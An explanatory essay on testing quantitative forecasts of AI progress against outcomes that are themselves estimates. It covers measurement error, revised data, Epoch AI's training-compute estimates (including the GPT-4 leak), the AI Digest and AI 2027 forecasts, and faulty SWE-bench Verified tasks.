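# Testing models of AI progress against data that are themselves estimates

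## Forecasts, outcomes and the errors in outcomes

A quantitative model of AI progress uses equations to forecast an unknown quantity from known ones, such as the date or the computing power used in training. The unknown quantity may be how well the best AI systems will do on a test, what they will cost to build, or how much money they will earn. A backtest checks the model by comparing its output with observed values for a period that is already over. For AI, those observed values are often estimates themselves. Developers keep much of what they know about their systems secret, test scores vary with how the test is run, and organisations sometimes revise their numbers after the backtest.

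In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort the quantitative methods into expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models that start from the growth of computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends. Much of this work tries to predict a distant event. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047; a year earlier the median had been 2060. Such forecasts can't be checked yet, so tests have to use quantities that already have values. Sarma and colleagues found too few resolved forecasts and too few independent checks on the field's influential models, and they recommended systematically comparing predictions with outcomes as the evidence comes in.

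### How a backtest works

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One method first uses a straight line to relate a language model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two systems' answers. It then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score between 0 and 100%.

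For the backtest, they sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted the line and the curve to the oldest group and predicted the scores of the next group, then fitted them to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. For the systems that were the best of their time, the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) was 9.5 percentage points. Predicting scores directly from the release date gave an error of 12.5 points, while a version that replaced the Chatbot Arena rating with a composite of benchmark scores had the lowest error, at 8.2. They warn that these averages are noisy because few systems count as the best of their time. They then used the version with the Chatbot Arena rating to forecast a top score of 87% by January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems.

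A modeller who tests a method on past data already knows the outcome, and may choose the method because it happens to fit. A forecast recorded in advance avoids this problem, but can't be checked until the outcome is known. In both cases, the result of the test can depend on small differences between prediction and outcome. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability and extrapolates the trend. The same extrapolation made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. Whether such a small miss is meaningful depends on how accurately the authors measured that progress.

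### The observed value and its error

Write *x* for the true value of a quantity, *y* for the observed value and *e* for the measurement error. Then

*y* = *x* + *e*.

If *f* is the forecast, the miss that a grader sees is

*y* − *f* = (*x* − *f*) + *e*,

the real miss plus the error. Suppose the forecast is 60 and the true value is 65. With an error of +5 the observed value is 70, and the forecast looks twice as bad as it was. With an error of −5 it looks perfect.

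The grader knows *y* and *f* but cannot separate *x* from *e*. JCGM (2012), an international committee on measurement, calls the true value "in practice, unknowable" in its vocabulary of measurement terms. But a grader can study how *y* was produced and judge from that how large *e* is likely to be. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public data behind AI forecasts, Costa (2026) sets out what such a study has to cover for a benchmark score. He writes the score as an error plus a function of the AI system, the benchmark and its version, the prompting, the computing budget during the test, the scoring procedure and the date. A change in the prompting or the budget can therefore change the score even when the system stays the same.

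The error can arise in four ways, and one figure may suffer from several of them at once.

Random error differs from one data point to the next and tends to average out over many. For example, a language model that solves a problem only on some attempts will get a slightly different score each time somebody reruns the test.

Shared error is error that many data points have in common, so averaging does not remove it. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from one programme, in which the evaluation organisation METR estimates the time horizons of AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete at a stated success rate. If METR had overestimated how long its tasks take people, all 52 figures would be too high.

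When a definition is disputed, testers can all measure correctly and still get different values. Pimpale and colleagues ran the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with deliberately simple software around it, and it solved about 33% of the problems. The best public set-up with the same model reached 62.2%. Both are valid scores, but they differ in elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, software and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a system can do. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 87% with strong elicitation and 54% with weak. A grader who compared a result from one set-up with the forecast for the other could record an error of 33 points even if both forecasts were correct.

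Outcomes can be corrected after publication, which changes the measured error of a forecast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, first reported the best 2025 score on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast in a survey had been 60%, so the correction doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

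Economists have dealt with revisions for much longer, and they call a version of a dataset as it stood on a given date a "vintage". The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps a public archive of vintages because, as The FRED Blog's *ALFRED at 15* explains, the early, less accurate figures show what people knew at the time. Some revisions correct mistakes. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* mentions an index of economic policy uncertainty that jumped by 300% in the release of January 6, 2021, an error that the publisher corrected the next day. Other revisions are routine. The economist Charles Manski described in a VoxEU column how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates a quarter's gross domestic product one month after the quarter ends, partly by extrapolating trends, then publishes new estimates after two and three months, with annual and five-yearly revisions to follow.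 Because growth figures may be revised, the Bank of England draws past growth, as well as future growth, as a band of possible values.

Data vintages matter for both the inputs and the outcomes of a backtest. The forecasting model should receive only the data that existed at the time of the forecast, and the grader has to choose which version of the outcome to use. Supplying the right inputs is difficult for AI. For example, a Chatbot Arena rating has meaning only relative to the other systems in the pool, so a 2024 system's rating can shift as newer systems enter.

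Later data do not correct every error. Manski (2015) distinguishes transitory uncertainty, which later data reduce, from permanent uncertainty, which comes from data that nobody collects, and conceptual uncertainty, which concerns what a statistic means. His example of the permanent kind is household income in the United States, where 41 to 47% of the households that took part in the official survey between 2002 and 2012 gave incomplete answers. The Census Bureau fills the gaps by imputation, which means inferring missing values from other variables. In this case it copies the answer of a similar household. The counterpart in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Costa found no estimate of it for 19 of the 27 closed systems in his sample (those whose developers do not release the trained system for others to run). Imputation is especially risky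 in a backtest. If an analyst fills in a missing compute figure from the historical trend, the forecast of a model that extrapolates the same trend will match that figure, but the match will not be evidence that the model is accurate.

### Errors as factors

Many measures of AI progress grow by multiplication. Training compute has risen by many powers of ten, and time horizons have gone from seconds to hours. On an ordinary scale the latest values would be far larger than all the earlier ones, so analysts usually compare such figures on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on that scale stand for equal factors, and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. For a projection to the end of 2030, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a straight line to the logarithms of METR's time horizons at 80% success for ten of OpenAI's GPT language models. Benchmark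 scores are an exception, since a percentage cannot pass 100 and forecasters mostly compare scores in percentage points.

The logarithm also suits the errors, because estimates of compute or cost tend to be wrong by a multiplicative factor. Suppose a system's true training compute is 10²⁵ floating point operations (FLOP) and an analyst's estimate is three times too high, 3 × 10²⁵. The base-10 logarithms are 25 and 25.48, so the error is 0.48 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). An estimate three times too low has a logarithm of 24.52 and an error of −0.48. The two errors are the same size on the logarithmic scale, but in plain FLOP the overestimate is off by 2 × 10²⁵ and the underestimate by only a third of that. The equation *y* = *x* + *e* still holds if all three terms are logarithms.

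An error of a factor of 3 equals about 1.6 doublings. For a quantity that doubles every six months, that is nine and a half months of growth, so a forecast that was exactly right could appear to be nine and a half months early or late.

### Two sets of forecasts

From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, AI Digest, a website of explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran a survey asking for forecasts for 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). After filtering, it had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Five questions asked for the best score by the end of 2025 on a benchmark: SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, RE-Bench (open-ended problems in machine learning research), Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems). Four asked whether OpenAI would report higher levels of risk from its systems in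 cybersecurity, autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One asked for the combined annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The last asked what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls.

The organisers supplied background for each question, including the best result so far, but some of it was out of date. They gave 35% as the record on Cybench, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, so anyone who extrapolated from the lower figure started ten percentage points too low. OpenAI announced o3, a stronger system, midway through the survey, and forecasts made after the announcement tended to be higher. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after, according to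 the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The group forecast for each question is the median of the individual medians. Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and between 111 and 149 people gave a valid range on each of the seven numerical questions.

The survey is best read as a test of people who follow AI closely and expect it to move fast, not of a cross-section of experts. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome for humanity. A few were well-known forecasters, including Ajeya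 Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came fourteenth.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped to write the survey, then resolved the questions, which means he chose the value that counted as the outcome of each. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. Several resolutions required judgement. xAI acquired the social network X after the survey closed, so the organisers planned to estimate how much of its revenue came from AI. OpenAI rewrote its risk categories in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave two of the four risk questions unresolved. In the final grading, the weapons question resolved as yes and only the persuasion question stayed open. On RE-Bench, the median forecast of 1.1 was close to the observed value of 1.13, but this agreement may rest on a measurement error. The 1.13 comes from Google's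 Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if tested.

The other set of forecasts comes from AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might advance, going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. It includes numerical predictions for compute, benchmark scores, time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the predictions for 2025 with what happened.

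For the largest training run of 2025, the group had only a best guess at what had happened and reported "extremely wide uncertainty". A gap between the scenario and that guess could therefore come from an error in either one. When a forecast of benchmark scores, time horizons, costs or revenue disagrees with the observed value, it is similarly unclear which is wrong.

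## Training compute: GPT-4 and the undisclosed models after it

Many forecasts of AI progress start from training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better. Some laws also use it to decide which models to regulate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't usually publish the figure for their leading models. Forecasters mostly take it from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,600 models going back to 1950. Epoch copies the number if the developer has reported it and otherwise estimates it in one of three ways.

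### How Epoch AI estimates compute

The hardware method starts from what the chips could have done:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of one chip × utilization.

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, the worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI stated that one version, iGPT-L, took about 2,500 days of computing on a V100 chip. A V100 can perform 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With a utilization of 30%, the total is

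2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Epoch had to assume both the utilization and the 16-bit number format, which it inferred from the developer and the year.

The other direct method counts operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token it performs about two operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model): a multiplication and an addition. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six per parameter and token:

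compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token used twice in training counts twice. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so only the active parameters count. Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula then gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as shown in *Compute-intensive models*, a public table from Epoch's database. Meta reported the same total. Epoch prefers this method where it has the data, because it doesn't require a guess about utilization.

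For many leading models neither set of ingredients is public, so Epoch AI imputes their compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. To test this method, Epoch hid the compute of models for which it was known and imputed it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The worst estimate was for DeepSeek-V2, at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the actual figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

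Five of the seven test estimates were too high. That is a small sample, but one reason to expect overestimates is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At that rate, a curve fitted to last year's models would overestimate a new model's compute by the same factor. Epoch limits the problem by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it declined to impute a value for Google's later Gemini 2.0 Pro.

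Each database entry has a confidence grade that corresponds to a 90% interval. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "Likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "Speculative" one. For a Speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, the interval runs from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The grades are only a rough guide to the error in compute. Each grade covers compute, parameters and dataset size together, and reflects whichever is least certain. Epoch also has a separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, labeled "High-precision", "Low-precision" or "Speculative", and these labels don't always match the grades. The list labels ByteDance's Doubao-pro High-precision, but *Compute-intensive models* grades it Speculative, with a parameter count from a post on a Chinese site for investors. The list also labels GLM-4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, High-precision,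 though the entry depends on a guess of 200 billion parameters for which Epoch found no source.

### GPT-4: two calculations from one leak

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It left the model's size, hardware, training compute and data out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In July, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) gave details gathered from many unnamed sources. The article was behind the paywall of SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, but a summary soon leaked on Twitter. Thompson (2023), who keeps a public record of AI models, reproduces the summary. According to it, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at a utilization of 32 to 36%. The model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion were active for each token, and it was trained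 on about 13 trillion tokens, including repeats.

That is enough for both formulas. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With the middle of each range, the hardware method gives

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

and the operation count gives

6 × 2.8 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Before rounding, the two totals differ by less than 1%, and the leaked text's own figure is 2.15 × 10²⁵. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters instead of only the active ones would raise the second total to 1.4 × 10²⁶, more than six times as high.

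Both sets of numbers come from the same leak, so their close agreement doesn't independently confirm the total. They may even come from a single calculation. Engineers normally calculate utilization after a run, by dividing the operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed. For 25,000 A100s and the operation count above, this gives 36% for a 90-day run and 32% for a 100-day run, which is exactly the leaked range. Somebody probably derived the utilization from the parameters and tokens, in which case the hardware formula was bound to give the same total.

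The inputs are less certain than the precise total implies. In a later article, SemiAnalysis repeated the figures of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 90 to 100 days but gave the number of chips as about 20,000, which would require utilization of 40 to 44%. If utilization was 32 to 36% after all, the total falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leaked text also gives the work of processing one token as 560 trillion operations, a thousand times more than 280 billion parameters require. This error doesn't affect the total, but it suggests that nobody checked the text closely.

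The Decoder (2023), a news site, reported that the leak confirmed most of what people such as the programmer George Hotz had already said about GPT-4. Hotz had described eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, while the leak has 16 of about 111 billion. Both versions total roughly 1.8 trillion parameters, but training compute depends on how many are active for each token. If each token passed through two experts of Hotz's size, 440 billion parameters would be active, and training on 13 trillion tokens would take 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

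Epoch's own estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. It also relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the training duration. In December 2025, Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, still used a duration of 90 to 100 days. The interval extends a factor of 2.6 downwards and 2.1 upwards, which is much narrower than the range implied by GPT-4's Speculative grade in the database. It is still wide for a backtest, because training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a factor of 2.1 to 2.6 equals about half a year of growth.

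An error in the GPT-4 figure would also affect Epoch's estimates for other models. Inflection, a smaller developer, said that its Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch raised this to 1.0 × 10²⁵ because the model outperformed a predecessor that had used that much. Elon Musk's company xAI said that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4, and that Grok-3 took around 15 times as much as Grok-2. Epoch based its estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3 on these statements and on information about xAI's chips. If the leak overstated GPT-4's compute, these estimates are likely to be too high as well.

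### The models after GPT-4

For most later models there has been no leak as detailed as the one about GPT-4. The table shows Epoch's estimates for some of the best known of these models.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main basis | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | benchmark scores | 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | a remark about its cost | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
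| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | benchmark scores | none |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | comparison with other models | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | number of chips, training time, xAI's statements | within a factor of 3 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok-3 and an assumed scale-up | none |
| GPT-5 (2025) | none | | probably below GPT-4.5 |

Anthropic disclosed only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch converted this into a compute estimate whose upper bound is nine times its lower bound. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch didn't have even a cost figure. It reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably used 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version, and that Opus 4, as a larger model, must have used more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each step relies on another estimate. Epoch grades the Opus 4 entry Speculative,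 which formally allows any value from 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of two methods disagreeing. Epoch AI's list gives its training compute as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure imputed from benchmark scores. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch instead estimated the hardware, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, and arrived at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization, the two low figures together give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the two high figures give 5.6 × 10²⁶. Combining the extremes exaggerates the range, but even the lower end is nearly twice the imputed value, and the upper end is almost nine times as high. The difference affects the dispute over whether any 2025 training run exceeded GPT-4.5, which matters for grading AI 2027.

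Epoch AI has given no figure for GPT-5's training compute. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large mass of text. New techniques at this stage teach models to reason at length before answering. Epoch roughly estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute needed before. Imputation fails for such models because a curve fitted to ordinary models would put their compute at up to ten times the true amount. Epoch doesn't impute values for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

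According to the same article, when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute spent on the larger. Two analysts with full access to a company's records could answer differently and get different totals, so more disclosure alone would not remove the uncertainty. This is an example of what Manski calls conceptual uncertainty.

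xAI has said more than its competitors about its training runs, and so its models are at the top of the public record. The record for Grok 4 is still thin. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours of H100 time, based on Grok-3's resources and an assumed scale-up, and describes xAI's statements as "often vague". At the 16-bit peak speed, that many hours would allow at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ therefore implies a utilization of 57%, above the usual 30 to 50%. Part of the run may have used 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's peak speed, or one of the two estimates may be off.

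In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though the model was released in July 2025. At the historical growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either growth has slowed or developers have trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate. Slower growth would count against a forecast that extrapolated the trend, while larger undisclosed models would support it, and the public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

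Developers seem to have become less open about frontier models, so errors in compute estimates are largest for the models that forecasters most want to predict. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries. Three of the 21 from 2023 and 2024 are rated Speculative, compared with seven of the 12 from 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, and none of the 19 is rated High-precision. The nine High-precision entries come from Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Inflection and three Chinese developers. Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch lists them because of their performance and the number of chips their developers have.

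### Circular tests

An imputed value can't serve as evidence about the relationship that produced it. Suppose an analyst fits a curve *s* = *g*(*C*) that predicts a benchmark score *s* from training compute *C*. For a model whose compute is unknown, the analyst inverts the curve and records *C* = *g*⁻¹(*s*). If someone later tests whether compute predicts the score, the prediction for this model is *g*(*g*⁻¹(*s*)) = *s*, so the error is zero whatever the true compute was. Epoch uses the median over several benchmarks, so its imputed points fall near the curve rather than exactly on it, but they still make compute look like a better predictor than it is.

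Imputed compute values also hide gains in efficiency. If a developer reaches last year's score with a third of last year's compute, imputation assigns the new model the old amount, so the improvement doesn't appear in the data. Epoch therefore says that analysts should exclude these values from any study of the relationship between benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field for filtering them. Studies that do so lose many of the best models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

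Mixed estimates are harder to deal with. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch combined benchmark scores with guesses about Google's hardware, and a score on the MMLU test of general knowledge went into the figure for Mistral Large 2. Benchmarks also affect which models are listed. To find candidates from lesser-known developers, Epoch looked for scores at least as high as those of the weakest models known to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. This search would miss a model that used a lot of compute but performed badly.

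Imputing compute from benchmark scores does less harm when the question doesn't involve benchmarks. Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere, using a snapshot of the database from January 7, 2025. Eleven important systems lacked a compute value, including the American models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Epoch imputed the values from benchmark scores. It found that the compute of the largest language models had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8 a year elsewhere. Adding the 11 imputed values did not noticeably change the results.

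The small effect is reassuring but unsurprising, since the trends rested on 109 models and at most a tenth of them had imputed compute values. The choice of statistical model made more difference. Under another rule for selecting the trend line, the rates became 3.5 and 4.3, and the time China would need to reach the level of the others fell from two years to one and a half. Imputation could still introduce bias. If it overstates compute more for each new generation of models, a trend based mostly on imputed values will be too steep.

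### Forecasts of how many models pass a threshold

Some forecasts predict how many models will exceed a fixed amount of compute. An error in a model's estimated compute changes this count only if it puts the model on the wrong side of the threshold. A small error can do that when the model is close to the threshold, while an estimate far from it can be wrong by a factor of five without changing the count.

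Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the world's total compute for AI, assumed what share would go into training published models, and divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Epoch's forecast, published a month later, starts from the cost of the largest training run, the number of notable models each year and how many of them come close to the largest. The table gives median forecasts, with 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning and the range from the conservative to the aggressive scenario for Epoch.

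| Forecast | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Epoch AI, above 10²⁶ FLOP | about 10 | about 30 (10 to 80) |

Both teams ran backtests. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their method to data from the same years. They report four models above 10²⁵ FLOP for 2023. Epoch's list also has four from that year: Inflection-2, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Only Inflection-2's compute was reported by its developer, and that figure is 1.0 × 10²⁵, right on the threshold. GPT-4's interval extends below the threshold, GPT-4 Turbo's value is imputed, and Gemini's is the mixture of scores and guesses. The true number could easily have been two or three, which would also have fallen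 within the forecast interval of 0 to 5.

Epoch fitted its model to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models in 2024. Across four compute thresholds it was off by 5 models on average, and with data only up to 2019 it was off by 8.5. Some of this error may come from the observed counts, which include only models with a compute estimate. In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable models that didn't build on an earlier one had an estimate. Missing estimates make the observed count too low, so a forecast that looks too high may have been right.

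For the predictions about 2025 and 2026, the natural comparison is Epoch's list. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, so even a perfect version would undercount the end of that year. It has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch names 22 more that it believes to be below the line but can't confidently rule out. The count depends heavily on how a grader treats the uncertain ones:

| Models counted as above 10²⁵ FLOP | Count |
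|---|---|
| Epoch's list | 33 |
| The list and the 22 that Epoch can't rule out | 55 |
| The list without 13 models estimated at less than three times the threshold | 20 |
| The same, also without the 8 models that have no numerical estimate | 12 |

Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2025 was 45. The published list would put the outcome near the bottom of their interval. The longest version would put it well above their median, and the two shortest would put it far outside the interval. The extreme versions are unlikely, because random errors would move some models up and others down, and a few of the 13 are not really in doubt. Nvidia, for example, published the parameters and tokens of Nemotron-4 340B, which give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

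Shared errors are a more realistic concern because they push several models over the threshold together. Seven values on the list come from benchmark scores alone. If the curves overstated all seven by the average factor of 2.2, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would fall below the threshold and GPT-4 Turbo would be at it.

So few models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP that one or two can decide whether a prediction matches the count. Grok-3 and Grok 4 are above that threshold by Epoch's estimates. Epoch also puts Claude Opus 4 above it, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, though its reasoning would also fit half that value, which is below the threshold. Estimates for GPT-4.5 fall below the threshold when based on its benchmark scores and above it when based on its hardware. A grader could therefore count two, three or four models by mid-2025. Two would be below Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11, and four would be inside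 it. Models without an estimate, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, might add to the total, as would any large model from the second half of the year.

The same ambiguity affects an older projection. Epoch AI had written that the top models would surpass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. By its later count, the first to do so was Grok-3, released in February 2025, so the projection was slightly early. But Epoch thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. If we use the hardware estimate and date models by their training rather than their release, the projection was correct.

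The forecasts for the end of 2026 fall due this month, but a list without 2026 models can't show whether 24 or 30 was closer.

### The European threshold

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed extra requirements on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Office can raise or lower this threshold.

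Even if every estimate were exact, Epoch's count would differ from the number of models under the law. EU guidelines that Epoch cites treat a modified model as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, so most adapted versions are not counted separately. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act would not cover models available only outside the EU, and that it may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose. Epoch's list includes three video generators (OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3) and four models from Chinese companies. Without these seven, the list would have 26 entries.

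The Act has so far done little to help forecasters. A developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the European Commission, but this does not make the figure public. None of the explanations on Epoch's list refers to a disclosure under the Act, although the newest models on the list came out shortly before the obligations began.

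## SWE-bench Verified: faulty tests and leaked answers

Outsiders can only estimate the training compute of most leading models, but anyone with access to a model can run it on a benchmark and count the correct answers. Even an exact count can misrepresent what the model can do, because the grading may be faulty or the model may have seen the answers in training. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that several forecasters used for their 2025 predictions, has both problems.

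### How the benchmark works

Each task is based on a reported problem that a programmer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The testing software then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else, so its tests pass on the old code and should still pass afterward. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

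The project's own programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so a test may require details that another correct fix would lack. The first version of the benchmark, from 2023, had many such tests, as well as vague problem descriptions and tests that failed for unrelated reasons, such as the wrong version of Python. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company tried to remove these faults in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 of those tasks became SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

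Some testers don't run all 500 tasks, because some need internet access or old software that doesn't work on every system. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about its own test runs, lists 484 usable tasks and notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. The exclusions have little effect on scores. Leaving out Epoch's 16 excluded tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%, and could shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points.

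### Three forecasts that were too high

The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual best was 80.9%. AI 2027 had predicted 85% by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score at that time was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the AI Futures Project called the progress "surprisingly slow". The statistical forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, 87% for January 2026, was about six points too high.

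Some survey respondents reasoned that coding tasks suit models trained to reason at length, that developers work specifically on this benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly from about 70% until they level off near 90%. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and found it "slightly puzzling" that scores had stayed so far below 90%.

Epoch doubted that faulty tasks explained the miss. Earlier analyses had put the share of faulty tasks at 5 to 10%, which would leave room for scores of 90 to 95%. Between them, the models in Epoch's own runs had solved 87% of the tasks. No single model necessarily solved that many in one run, but the figure showed that most of the tasks were possible. Epoch concluded that the models might have fallen short or the miss might be chance, and that forecasters as a group had little reason to change their views.

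### OpenAI's audit

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found far more faults. It ran its o3 model 64 times on each task and selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each selected task, and another team checked every fault they flagged.

OpenAI found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. It sorted them into these groups:

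| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
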